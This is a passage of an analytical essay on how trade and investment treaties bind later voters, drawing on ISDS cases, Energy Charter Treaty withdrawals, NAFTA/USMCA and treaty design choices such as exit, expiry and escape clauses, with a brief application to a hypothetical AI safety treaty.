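Trade and investment agreements are a good place to test whether being bound turns people against a commitment. A state that leaves an investment treaty may wait twenty years to regain full control over the policies it covered, whereas Britain could set its own rules for migrants from EU countries less than a year after leaving the EU. Private companies can also enforce many investment treaties, so voters sometimes learn of a commitment only when a foreign company demands compensation for a law they support.

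### How the agreements constrain later laws

A trade agreement mainly limits how a state treats foreign goods and services. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise tariffs above agreed levels or tax and regulate imports more harshly than similar domestic goods. Only another state can file a complaint about a breach. If the losing state keeps its law, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's exports. In December 2015 the US Congress repealed a rule requiring country-of-origin labels on beef and pork, days after the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate with tariffs worth about $1 billion a year.

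An investment treaty protects people and companies from one state who own property in another. Many claims rely on the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment. This promise forbids arbitrary conduct, and many tribunals have read it as also protecting expectations that the state created, for instance by guaranteeing a price for solar power. Treaties also commonly require the state to pay compensation for indirect expropriation, in which a measure destroys most of an investment's value but the owner keeps the title. Tribunals usually make an exception for reasonable, non-discriminatory rules that protect the public, but they have disagreed about how far this exception extends.

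Under investor–state dispute settlement (ISDS), a foreign investor can bring its claim straight to arbitration. It typically appoints one arbitrator, the state appoints another, and the two sides or an outside body choose the third. *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026), a campaign report against the system, counts more than 2,600 agreements that include it. The arbitrators normally award money and cannot strike down a law. Parliament therefore keeps its power to legislate, but three unelected arbitrators may later decide how much the state must pay for using it. A domestic company harmed by the same law can go only to the national courts.

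### Philip Morris and Uruguay's cigarette packets

In 2009 Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet, up from 50%. It also limited each brand to a single variety, so that smokers would not mistake some versions for safer ones. Philip Morris had to withdraw more than half the varieties it sold there. In 2010 it brought a claim through a Swiss subsidiary, under Uruguay's investment treaty with Switzerland. It argued that Uruguay had expropriated its trademarks and treated it unfairly, and eventually asked for about $22 million.

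The tribunal rejected every claim in July 2016. It held that a reasonable health measure, adopted in good faith, was not expropriation just because it reduced profits, and that a cigarette company could not expect tobacco rules to stay the same unless the state had specifically promised they would. One arbitrator dissented in part because he considered the single-variety rule arbitrary. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay the tribunal's fees and $7 million of Uruguay's roughly $10 million in legal costs.

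Uruguay kept its law, but the case took six years and cost the state about $3 million. Early in the dispute, before Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for the defence, the government considered softening the rules. Another small country without such a donor might have given way, so the outcome is only partly reassuring.

Philip Morris also challenged Australia's 2011 law on plain cigarette packaging. Its Hong Kong company acquired the Australian business after the government announced the policy, then brought a claim under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, without ruling on whether the law breached the treaty.

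### Vattenfall and Germany's nuclear exit

In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the permitted operating lives of Germany's nuclear power plants. The following March, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it changed course. Parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and phase out the rest by 2022. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, operated and partly owned two of the eight. In 2012 it brought a claim for about 4.7 billion euros under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy.

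The German companies RWE and E.ON had no treaty claim against their own state, so they went to the Federal Constitutional Court, as did Vattenfall. In 2016 the court held that parliament could end nuclear power but had to compensate owners for some production rights they could no longer use. In 2020 the court found parliament's first attempt at a compensation law inadequate and ordered it to try again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros, of which Vattenfall received about 1.4 billion and RWE 880 million. Vattenfall then dropped its arbitration, so the tribunal never decided whether Germany had breached the treaty.

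Under the settlement, Vattenfall and RWE received the same price per megawatt-hour for their unused production rights, so Vattenfall's access to arbitration does not seem to have got it a better rate. The threat of a large award may still have made the government more willing to settle with everyone. Most of the restraint on parliament came from Germany's own constitution. A later parliament can amend many parts of a constitution, but it cannot remove a foreign company's treaty rights by itself.

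### Do governments hold back?

Critics say that the threat of an investor's claim often matters more than the result. They call it regulatory chill when governments weaken, delay or abandon a measure because they fear having to pay compensation. Perrone and colleagues argue that investors often get what they want without bringing a case.

New Zealand provides unusually clear evidence that a legal challenge in one country can delay policy in another. In 2013 its government said it would introduce plain cigarette packaging, but only after the legal challenges to Australia's law were resolved. Parliament passed the legislation in 2016, after the arbitration against Australia had failed. Over the same period, however, Britain, Ireland and France all legislated for plain packaging without waiting. In a wider study of tobacco policy, the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke found that governments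 were less likely to adopt a measure while another country was facing a case over the same kind of measure. This suggests that a claim can slow the spread of a policy even if the state defending it eventually wins.

A case in Hamburg suggests that the threat of a treaty claim can also change the content of a rule. In 2009 Vattenfall claimed about 1.4 billion euros over the city's strict limits on how a new coal-fired power station could use water from the Elbe. The parties settled, and Hamburg relaxed the limits. Vattenfall had also challenged the limits in a German court, so the treaty claim was not the only pressure on the city.

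Studies of Canada have found mixed evidence that trade and investment agreements deter regulation. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries had begun to check proposed rules for trade and investment risks. Christine Côté studied Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation and found no observable deterrent effect, and many of the regulators she surveyed knew little about investment treaties. These findings are compatible, since lawyers may alter a few sensitive proposals without affecting the total number of rules.

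Regulatory chill is hard to measure because a minister who drops a proposal seldom explains why, and may have had several reasons. It can also be desirable, as when a treaty makes a government hesitate to seize a factory without paying. The democratic complaint is strongest when a government abandons a fair and popular measure because defending against even a weak claim would be expensive. There is good evidence of delay in particular cases, but much less that investment treaties reduce regulation overall.

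### Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty

Governments signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 to encourage energy cooperation after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Western companies wanted protection for oil and gas projects in countries whose courts they did not trust. Few people in western Europe expected claims against their own governments. Yet according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?*, investors had brought 162 cases by December 2023, about 70% of them by investors from one EU country against another. Many of these cases concerned cuts to subsidies for renewable energy. Climate campaigners focused on the treaty's protection of oil, gas and coal, but it could also have helped the move to clean power by making governments honour their promises to solar investors.

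A state can leave the Energy Charter Treaty on one year's notice, but Article 47(3) protects investments made before its departure for another twenty years. Italy's exit took effect on 1 January 2016, so earlier investments there remain protected until 2036. If Italian parliaments serve their full terms from now on, voters will have elected four of them between those dates. *What's New with the Energy Charter Treaty* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2015) expressed doubt that Italy was trying to escape claims over its solar subsidies, because the survival clause would still allow most of them. The government reportedly wanted to save the membership fee.

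Other governments tried reform before leaving. Talks on a modernised treaty began in 2017 and produced a draft in June 2022. Members adopted the changes in December 2024, but by then many European states had lost patience. *Recent fossil fuel arbitration claims based on the ECT* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2025) lists France, Germany, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom among those that had left or given notice. The EU gave notice in June 2024 and left a year later.

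Departures from the Energy Charter Treaty continued in 2026. In January the European Commission sent formal letters urging the remaining EU members to leave, arguing that the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive powers. In November Finland's government asked parliament for consent to withdraw. *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reports that the treaty was by then down to 41 states, seven of which had given notice. The firm expects little practical change in Finland, because Finland's separate investment treaties give similar protection to investors from most of the non-EU members. A government can therefore leave an unpopular treaty while remaining bound by much the same promises in other treaties.

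The modernised treaty kept the twenty-year survival clause but provided for the EU and its members to phase out protection for fossil fuels. If the changes entered into force, investments made before September 2025 would lose protection by the end of 2040 at the latest. The EU's departure in June 2025 leaves existing investments protected until June 2045. On paper, old oil and gas projects could therefore keep their protection more than four years longer than if the EU had stayed and the reform had taken effect.

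### Claims after exit

*Italy*, a list of cases kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, contains 14 Energy Charter claims against the Italian state. Investors began eight of these in 2016 or later, after Italy had left the treaty. At least four of the eight concerned cuts to solar subsidies. The claim by Rockhopper, a British oil company, concerned a decision made after Italy left.

Rockhopper wanted to develop the Ombrina Mare oil field in the Adriatic. The project had met strong local opposition, and Italy brought back a general ban on drilling within 12 miles of the coast. In February 2016 it refused the company a production licence. Rockhopper filed its claim in 2017, and Italy argued that the treaty did not allow an investor from one EU state to take another to arbitration (Britain was still a member). The tribunal rejected that argument in 2019. In August 2022 it found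 that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment and awarded 190 million euros plus interest.

Dupré and Kpenou put Rockhopper's initial investment at about 29 million euros, so the award was more than six times as large. Most of the award was for future profits. The reliance argument supports compensating an investor for what it spent, but it supports an award for lost profits much less strongly, especially on a project that was already politically contested.

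In June 2025 a review committee annulled the whole award because one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose relevant information, according to Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that the company filed its claim again and was due to receive 31 million euros from insurance against annulment. A new tribunal now has the case, so ten years after leaving the treaty, Italy is back in arbitration over a licence it refused when it was no longer a member.

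EU governments have tried to stop the survival clause from applying among themselves. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025) approved their agreement, which declares that the treaty never allowed an investor from one EU state to bring an arbitration claim against another, and that the survival clause therefore cannot preserve such claims. All the member states except Hungary signed the agreement in February 2026. The EU's highest court had already reached the same conclusion in 2021, but arbitrators continued to accept cases, and investors have sought payment through courts outside the EU. Investors can object that states should not retrospectively cancel rights that companies relied on when they spent money.

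The agreement also leaves investors from non-EU countries free to bring claims. Dupré and Kpenou found 24 known cases between April 2022 and the end of 2024. Only half involved an EU investor suing another EU state, and UK-based investors brought eight of the 24. The EESC's *Decision on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty*, an opinion from an EU advisory committee, therefore recommends similar agreements with countries such as the United Kingdom. Voters in a departing state can shorten the survival period only if other governments agree to give up protection for their own investors.

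### Protests before anyone was bound

The largest public protests concerned agreements that were not yet in force. In 2013 the EU and the United States began talks on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), while the EU was finishing a similar agreement with Canada (CETA). When the European Commission consulted the public about investment protection in TTIP, it received almost 150,000 replies, nearly all through online campaigns against investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). Police estimated that 150,000 people marched in Berlin against the two agreements in October 2015, and the organisers claimed 250,000. In surveys for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, the share of Germans who thought TTIP a good thing fell from 55% in 2014 to 17% in 2016.

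Secrecy was a common complaint. EU governments did not publish their negotiating instructions until October 2014, more than a year after the talks began. Publishing them did not calm the opposition. Campaigners also objected to American food standards, the privatisation of public services and foreign companies' power to sue governments.

TTIP talks stopped after Donald Trump's first election in 2016. CETA went ahead after the EU and Canada replaced arbitrators appointed by the disputing parties with a permanent court whose judges they would choose in advance. Even so, the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, delayed signing until it got further assurances. Most of CETA has applied since 2017, but its investment court cannot begin work until every EU member has ratified it. Either side can withdraw from CETA on about six months' notice, but existing investments then remain protected for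 another twenty years. This period of protection received much less public attention than the court.

### Governments that ended their treaties

Governments in several other regions turned against investment treaties after investors brought claims under them. South Africa let a group of treaties with European states end after foreign mining investors challenged its policy of black economic empowerment. India lost its first known case in 2011, faced a series of further claims, and gave notice to end more than 50 treaties from 2016. Indonesia, Bolivia and Venezuela also ended some of theirs. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found that developing countries generally kept signing investment treaties with little attention to the risks until an investor brought a claim against them. These governments were surprised by the claims rather than by the treaties' length, which the text had always stated.

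Ecuador withdrew from its investment treaties after large awards to oil companies, and its 2008 constitution restricted international arbitration. In an April 2024 referendum, President Daniel Noboa asked voters to allow international arbitration of investment disputes again, and about 65% voted no. The same voters approved most of his security proposals, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a simple protest against the government.

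### The WTO's missing judges

The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between states and needed three judges for each case. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then refused to approve any new ones. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear further appeals, and the Biden administration continued the refusal. A state that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that no one can hear, unless it has joined a substitute arrangement set up by the EU and others.

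American officials complained that the WTO's appeal judges had invented obligations that members never negotiated, particularly on duties against unfairly cheap imports. Waldron raises the same problem in his objection from independent judgement. The ordinary remedy for a bad interpretation is to change the law, but WTO members almost always decide by consensus, so any state that liked a ruling could block the change. The United States could have left the WTO on six months' notice, but it instead disabled the appeals body and kept the benefits of membership.

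### NAFTA and its replacement

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994 and allowed any member to leave on six months' notice. Economists led by Jiwon Choi and Ilyana Kuziemko later found that American counties dependent on the industries most exposed to Mexican competition lost many jobs compared with other counties. These counties had traditionally voted for Democrats, but they turned away from the party in the mid-1990s, under a Democratic president who had pushed the agreement through Congress. By 2000 they were voting mostly for Republicans in House elections.

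Trump campaigned against NAFTA in 2016 and replaced it with the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. The House of Representatives had approved NAFTA by only 234 votes to 200, but it approved USMCA by 385 to 41 after Democrats obtained stronger terms on labour. USMCA ended ISDS between the United States and Canada and limited it between the United States and Mexico. Investors could continue to bring claims under NAFTA for only three more years.

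A tribunal also read that three-year provision narrowly. The Canadian company TC Energy claimed $15 billion because President Biden cancelled its Keystone XL oil pipeline in January 2021. In 2024 the arbitrators dismissed the claim, since NAFTA had ended before the cancellation and no longer bound the United States. Under such a rule, Rockhopper could not have challenged a licence decision that Italy made after leaving the Energy Charter Treaty.

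USMCA has a sixteen-year term, with a joint review in the sixth year at which all three governments can extend it for another sixteen. At the first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted an extension, but the United States refused one on the existing terms. Its trade representative said he would continue negotiating over "shortcomings" and trade deficits. The agreement stays in force with annual reviews and will expire in 2036 unless all three governments agree to renew it. National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* explains that this process is separate from the right to withdraw on six months' notice, which the United States had not used. The three governments had still not renewed the agreement in late November, according to Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026).

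The wide margin in the House did not protect the agreement, because the decision to extend it lay with the president. Trump declined to extend his own agreement, which he had launched as "the best agreement we've ever made", according to Japan Today's *U.S. declines to extend North American trade deal*. The refusal gave the United States a reason to demand new concessions every year while its exporters kept their access to the other two markets. Canada or Mexico could gain much less from the same clause, because both depend more on the American market than the United States does on theirs.

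### Lost control or unwelcome results?

The political scientists Ryan Brutger and Anton Strezhnev found that American and Canadian newspapers gave more coverage to investor claims against their own country than to claims that their own companies brought abroad. In their survey experiments, people who read about a claim against their own country became less supportive of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). ISDS also became unpopular in the United States, which has won or settled every investor claim against it, so people evidently can object to ISDS without seeing their government lose.

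People may object to losing control or only to particular results. A 2022 study of European human rights courts by Strezhnev, with Mikael Rask Madsen, Juan Mayoral and Erik Voeten, tested both explanations. People in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom read about disputes over an extradition, a fine for burning Qurans and an eviction. The researchers varied who won and whether the European court disagreed with the national court. Respondents cared a great deal about who won but hardly at all about whether the European court had overruled a national one. Even nationalists accepted a European ruling if they liked the result.

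These courts protect individuals, so the finding may not carry over to a tribunal that awards taxpayers' money to an oil company. The respondents also read about an international court overruling national judges, which may bother people less than overruling an elected parliament. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that voters resent decisions just because they are foreign. The finding fits the Brexit evidence less well, since many Leave voters said that where decisions were taken mattered most to them. A short experiment about one dispute may not capture resentment that builds over years of membership.

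In *Thinking Ahead* (2013), Daniel Blake argued that leaders who expect to stay in office have more reason to keep their freedom to set policy later, because they will have to live with a treaty's restrictions themselves. Leaders who expect to lose power soon can leave those restrictions to their successors. Blake tested this on a sample of more than 300 investment agreements by examining how far each government had reserved the right to favour domestic companies over foreign ones. Governments with longer time horizons reserved more room to do so.

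Blake's finding supports the turn claim because it suggests that governments with the least time left in office tend to bind their successors most. It does not prove that they meant to tie a rival's hands, which is what Rodrik objected to. A weak government may also bind its successors because it urgently needs foreign investment or has less power to bargain for exceptions.

### What drove the reaction

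Agreements with different terms met different kinds of opposition, which helps to separate the possible causes.

| Agreement | Time needed to leave | Can investors sue the state? | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter Treaty | One year, then twenty more for existing investments | Yes | Departure of the EU and many European states |
| EU–Canada | About six months, then twenty years for existing investments | Only once all EU members ratify | Mass protests before it was in force |
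| EU–Japan | Six months | No | Little public protest |
| NAFTA | Six months | Yes | Loss of support where jobs disappeared, then replacement |
| WTO | Six months | No | US block on new appeal judges |

The length of a commitment seldom set off the opposition. Governments could leave NAFTA and the WTO at short notice, yet both agreements met fierce resistance. The Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause attracted little attention until investors began to sue western European governments. Its main effect came later, when voters and governments found that leaving the treaty did not end the claims. A long survival clause is therefore a serious democratic problem, even if it may not provoke much backlash at first.

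Private enforcement, which lets foreign investors take governments to tribunals, best explains the reaction to investment treaties. The EU negotiated its agreement with Japan behind closed doors, as it did TTIP and CETA, but the Japan agreement left out investment protection and provoked far less protest. This comparison isn't conclusive, because many Europeans also distrusted American food standards and had no similar worry about Japan. India and South Africa turned against their treaties after companies had brought claims, which supports the same explanation. It probably also mattered that only foreign investors could use the tribunals, and that they sometimes won far more than they had spent.

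For trade agreements, the distribution of gains mattered more. NAFTA lost support in places that lost jobs. European farmers have protested against the EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur because they fear cheaper beef, although the agreement has no investor-state dispute settlement. Secrecy seems to have made people more suspicious of agreements they already had other reasons to dislike. The American complaint about the WTO's judges was different because it concerned obligations that grew after ratification and that no member could easily correct.

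An AI safety agreement, like a trade agreement, would distribute its burdens and benefits unevenly. Limits on training powerful systems would fall heavily on a few companies and the regions where they operate, while the benefit to everyone else would be the absence of an accident. The agreement would also need some secrecy, because inspectors could not publish a company's designs or the details of a dangerous capability. Its rules would have to change as the technology did, so a governing body might add obligations that no parliament had considered. Drafters could, however, choose how long the agreement lasts.

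Private enforcement is the easiest of these features to avoid, since only the member states need a right to complain. But older investment treaties could still let investors bring claims. Suppose Country A closes a foreign-owned computing centre because its new AI treaty requires it to. The owner might claim compensation under an investment treaty that Country A signed decades ago, or even one it has already left. The five members of the AI treaty could agree to rule out claims by their own investors, as EU states have tried to do. They could not waive the rights of investors from a sixth country without that country's consent.

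## Terms that keep a commitment open to later voters

Drafters who want a treaty to outlast one government can still decide when members may leave, who may change the rules, and what happens when a member temporarily cannot comply. Each choice addresses some, but not all, of the four claims against binding later voters (consent, revision, turn and scrutiny). Each also makes the commitment somewhat less valuable to foreign partners.

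### Exit timed to elections

A right to leave answers the revision and turn claims only if a new majority can use it soon enough. Bavaria's constitutional court has considered how soon that should be. Germany's states regulate gambling through a common treaty, and under the version that took effect in July 2012, no state could leave until after June 2021. Bavarian law lets anyone challenge a legal rule as unconstitutional. An individual and several businesses did so, arguing among other things that nine years was too long for a democracy to bind itself.

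The court rejected that argument but limited how long some treaties can bind the state. According to its summary of the ruling, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 25. September 2015* (2015), democracy does not require a right to leave a treaty during the current parliament, or as soon as a new one meets. But a treaty that comprehensively regulates an important field of state law may bind the state for more than five years, the length of a Bavarian parliament, only in exceptional cases. These include treaties that set up an expensive organisation or test a new kind of regulation over a longer trial period. The gambling treaty qualified because it opened part of the sports betting market for the first time, in stages.

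The Bavarian Constitutional Court reasoned that democratic power is temporary, so an agreement with continuing duties must include a way to end it. But it thought that letting states leave immediately after each election would go too far, because they could no longer count on an agreement lasting for any useful period. The court set no general limit on how long states can be bound before they may leave, and said the limit depends mainly on what the treaty covers.

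The ruling concerns states within one federation, which share a constitution and federal courts. Sovereign states have weaker remedies against a partner that breaks an agreement, so they have some reason to want longer terms. The exception also allows a long commitment. Bavarians elected new parliaments in 2013 and 2018, and neither could leave the gambling treaty before the nine years were up. The trial that justified this term went badly. Courts blocked the award of the 20 planned betting licences, and the states had to agree on a new text to drop that limit before the nine years ended. A trial justifies binding later parliaments only while it is still producing evidence.

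The Bavarian standard has a practical advantage because it counts years rather than elections. If a treaty let a member leave after any election, the collapse of a government in its first year could let the member leave almost at once. With a fixed date, partners know how long they can rely on a member, though they will hesitate to pay for anything that needs its help after that date.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also gave weight to the right to leave when it reviewed the EU's Lisbon Treaty. Its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) describes the EU as an association of states that remain sovereign. The treaty's new exit clause supported that description because it confirmed that Germany could reverse its decision to join. But in the tax case six years later, the court gave withdrawal clauses little weight because the executive decides whether to use them. A parliament can remove that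 difficulty by passing a law that requires the government to give notice of withdrawal whenever parliament votes to leave.

### Changing the rules by majority

Leaving an agreement is of little use to voters who dislike one rule but want to keep the rest, as Britain and Canada both found. If members can change the rules by majority vote, a new government has some chance of getting what it wants without leaving. But a majority can also impose new duties on a country whose voters oppose them.

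The International Whaling Commission shows how much the size of the required majority matters. In 1982 its members voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the decision by 1990. Both imposing and lifting the suspension required three-quarters of the votes, and the whaling countries never got that many. Norway had used its right to object, which exempted it from the suspension, and it continued whaling as a member. Japan had withdrawn its objection in the 1980s, and it left the commission after members rejected another of its proposals in 2018. Two countries are not much evidence, but they suggest that a member has less reason to leave if it can opt out of a majority's decision.

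German courts have limited how far joint decisions can replace a parliament's own. In the gambling case, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof struck down a power that let the state premiers jointly change the number of betting licences, and another that let a joint board issue advertising rules. It held that citizens must be able to trace a binding rule to a particular state. But it allowed the board to decide individual licence applications by majority, even though Bavaria had no veto, because these decisions only carried out the treaty and had no great political weight.

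The Lisbon ruling concerned treaty changes that need no new ratification. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature has a special responsibility for such changes, and that the German law accompanying the treaty gave its two chambers too small a role in them. Germany could not complete its ratification until parliament had corrected this, which took about three months, a short delay for a safeguard that lasts as long as the treaty. Majority amendment is therefore a fair substitute for exit on technical matters, but on politically important ones a parliament should vote before its minister does or have the right to opt out afterwards.

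### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry clause shifts the burden to the treaty's supporters, who have to win a new decision to keep it. This answers the revision claim well if the decision returns to voters or their parliaments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how an expiry clause can fail to return the decision to them.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five that already had them promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Several governments without nuclear weapons, including Italy's, were reluctant to renounce them permanently. The negotiators therefore set a first term of 25 years, starting when the treaty took effect in 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of all members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

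More than 100 governments sponsored a proposal to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and the 1995 conference adopted it without a vote. The decision bound every member without requiring ratification. States without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament principles and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In exchange, they gave up their best means of pressure, the possibility that the treaty would lapse. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an agreed final document.

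Making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 had a serious argument behind it, since a state can give up nuclear weapons more safely if it knows that its neighbours will not be free to build them in 25 years. Voters might well have accepted that argument, but few had any say in the decision because their parliaments had approved the extension procedure decades earlier. A treaty can avoid this problem by requiring each member's parliament to vote before its government supports an extension.

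The 1991 protocol on protecting the Antarctic environment bans mining in Antarctica. From 2048, any state with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the protocol. Until then, any change requires the agreement of all the voting states. Newspapers regularly misreport 2048 as the year the mining ban ends.

Lifting the mining ban would still be difficult after 2048. A majority of the protocol's members would have to support the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting states would then have to ratify it, including all of the original 26, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. If a conference adopted a change that did not take effect within three years, any member could leave on two years' notice, an exit the United States had insisted on.

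The earliest a country could leave by this route is 2053, 55 years after the protocol took effect. A country that votes every four years would hold 13 elections in that time. Such a long wait would be very hard to defend for most policies, but a mining ban takes less from later voters because the minerals will still be there in 2053, and nobody could undo the damage from a mine.

An expiry date can also end a commitment that voters would have kept. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Joe Biden's new administration agreed to the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The limits then expired in February 2026, although neither country's voters had decided against them. Reviews carry a different danger, because the member that depends least on an agreement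 can use its review to demand concessions, as the United States did with NAFTA's successor.

### Leaving for stated reasons

Many arms control treaties allow a member to leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered that member's "supreme interests". The wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A member that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty under such a clause must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Each government judges its own supreme interests, so the clause restrains it mainly by making it explain its decision in public.

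North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American and South Korean military exercises and a demand for inspections. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, which left the other members no time to respond. Those members have never agreed on whether it lawfully left. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

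A stricter definition of supreme interests would probably not have stopped North Korea. Two changes to the exit terms might have helped its partners more. The notice period could restart in full if a state suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it. A departing state could also be required to keep under inspection any nuclear equipment and material it acquired as a member. Several governments have proposed something like this second rule, a survival clause limited to what membership made possible.

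The clause suits emergencies better than changes in what voters want. In 2000 George W. Bush campaigned for a national missile defence system, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited. After winning, he gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, citing the threat of attack by terrorists and hostile states. A change of public opinion was not a valid reason to leave under the treaty. A government in this position has to present its election promise as a response to an emergency, so voters learn less about why it is leaving. Where a treaty concerns ordinary policy, it would be more honest to let a new majority leave without giving a special reason.

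### Temporary relief

A government in difficulty may need only a year's release from one duty. An escape clause can provide this, and supporters argue that it keeps members in the agreement by giving them an alternative to leaving. But other members cannot easily tell whether the government really needs the relief.

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, mathematically modelled two countries that limit their tariffs. Each government knows how much pressure its own industries are putting on it, but its partner does not. If an escape clause lets a government move to a higher tariff limit without penalty whenever it reports exceptional pressure, it will always report exceptional pressure, and only the higher limit will matter.

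Relief becomes useful in their model when the government must give something up to use it. The government could compensate its partner, accept an exact tariff instead of choosing any level up to a maximum, or lose the right to use the clause again for a time. World Trade Organization rules on emergency tariffs already include such a wait, normally as long as the previous period of relief.

An invented example shows why the price of suspending a duty matters. A year's suspension is worth 12 to a government in a crisis and 3 in an ordinary year, and its partners lose 5 either way. A crisis occurs one year in five.

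| Rule | When the government suspends the duty | Average yearly gain for all members together |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | Never | 0 |
| Free relief | Every year | −0.2 |
| Relief for a payment of 5 | Only in a crisis | 1.4 |

Free relief leaves the members as a group worse off than no relief, because the government also uses it when it gains less than its partners lose. If the government has to compensate its partners for their loss, it will use relief only when it gains more than they lose.

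Bagwell and Staiger show when an escape clause makes an agreement more valuable, but their model is not evidence that real governments stay in an agreement because of one. Europe's experience is consistent with both parts of their argument. Members of the Schengen area, which have abolished routine checks at their shared borders, may temporarily reintroduce them in response to a serious threat. France did so in November 2015 and was still renewing the checks ten years later, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a government needs a new threat to continue beyond six months. France does not compensate its partners for the checks. It has also remained in the area, and a stricter rule might have made membership much harder to defend at home.

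Escape clauses give a new majority little if it objects to the policy itself. They help mainly with time inconsistency.

### Wide agreement at the start

The turn claim is weak against a treaty that both main parties support. Denmark's constitution encourages such agreement by requiring either the consent of five-sixths of parliament or a referendum before the country transfers powers to an international body.

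Voters can reject a treaty that most of their representatives support. In 1992 the Danish parliament approved the EU's Maastricht Treaty by 130 votes to 25. Because the majority was less than five-sixths of all members, the government had to hold a referendum, and 50.7% of voters rejected the treaty. The other member states then offered Denmark exemptions from parts of it, including the single currency and joint defence, and nearly 57% voted in favour in 1993. The referendum rule delayed Denmark's ratification by about a year, and the exemptions have let its voters reconsider single parts of the treaty. Danes have since voted to keep the currency exemption and, in 2022, to give up the defence exemption.

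In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) argues that wide support makes a treaty less likely to last. He compares world trade agreements, which often passed narrowly after bitter fights between exporters and protected industries, with investment treaties, which parliaments approved with hardly any opposition. Governments later abandoned or renegotiated many investment treaties, while the trade system survived unwelcome rulings. He thinks this is because a hard political fight leaves behind organised groups that will defend what they won, whereas few people defend a treaty nobody had to fight for once it becomes expensive.

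Nzelibe also gives reasons that have little to do with how many people voted for a treaty. If a state breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise their tariffs in response. A poor country that breaks an investment treaty with a rich one faces no equivalent response, because the rich country's laws usually protect foreign investors anyway. Groups also can't easily tell in advance whether an investment treaty will hurt them, so few see a reason to oppose it. These differences could explain the pattern even if consensus had no effect. The trade system also looks less sturdy than it did in 2018, because its appeals body stopped working in 2019.

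His evidence is still a useful warning against treating a large majority as proof of commitment. Investment treaties passed with wide support because few people had examined them. A government that wants both support and scrutiny should give the opposition a reason to look for faults. One way is to hold two votes with an election between them, as Sweden does when it amends its constitution. Parties then have to take a position on the treaty during the campaign, and voters can reject it before the long commitment begins. The delay can be serious when partners are waiting or a danger is close.

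### A six-part test

In his Verfassungsblog article, Perez set two conditions, stricter deliberation beforehand and a release mechanism afterwards. Both are sound, but they are too general for a parliament to use in deciding whether a particular draft is acceptable. Six more specific questions follow from the arguments and cases so far.

| Part | Question for the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did the main parties support it, or could voters reject it at an election before the long commitment began? |
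| Aim | What would people abroad, or later voters, lose if a new parliament changed the policy? |
| Scope | Does each duty serve that aim, and does it end when the aim no longer needs it? |
| Evidence | Has the opposition seen the case for the treaty, and will someone independent check whether it still holds? |
| Revision | Can a country change or escape one rule without leaving altogether? |
| Exit | Can a newly elected majority leave within its own term, paying no more than its partners lose by having relied on it? |

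The first four questions develop Perez's condition about deliberation, and the last two develop his condition about release. Perez's article for Verfassungsblog offers a useful model for evidence: the parliaments of Britain and New Zealand review climate policy using reports from independent monitoring bodies. A treaty could create a similar body that reports to every member's parliament, so that voters hear about failures from someone other than the government that signed it.

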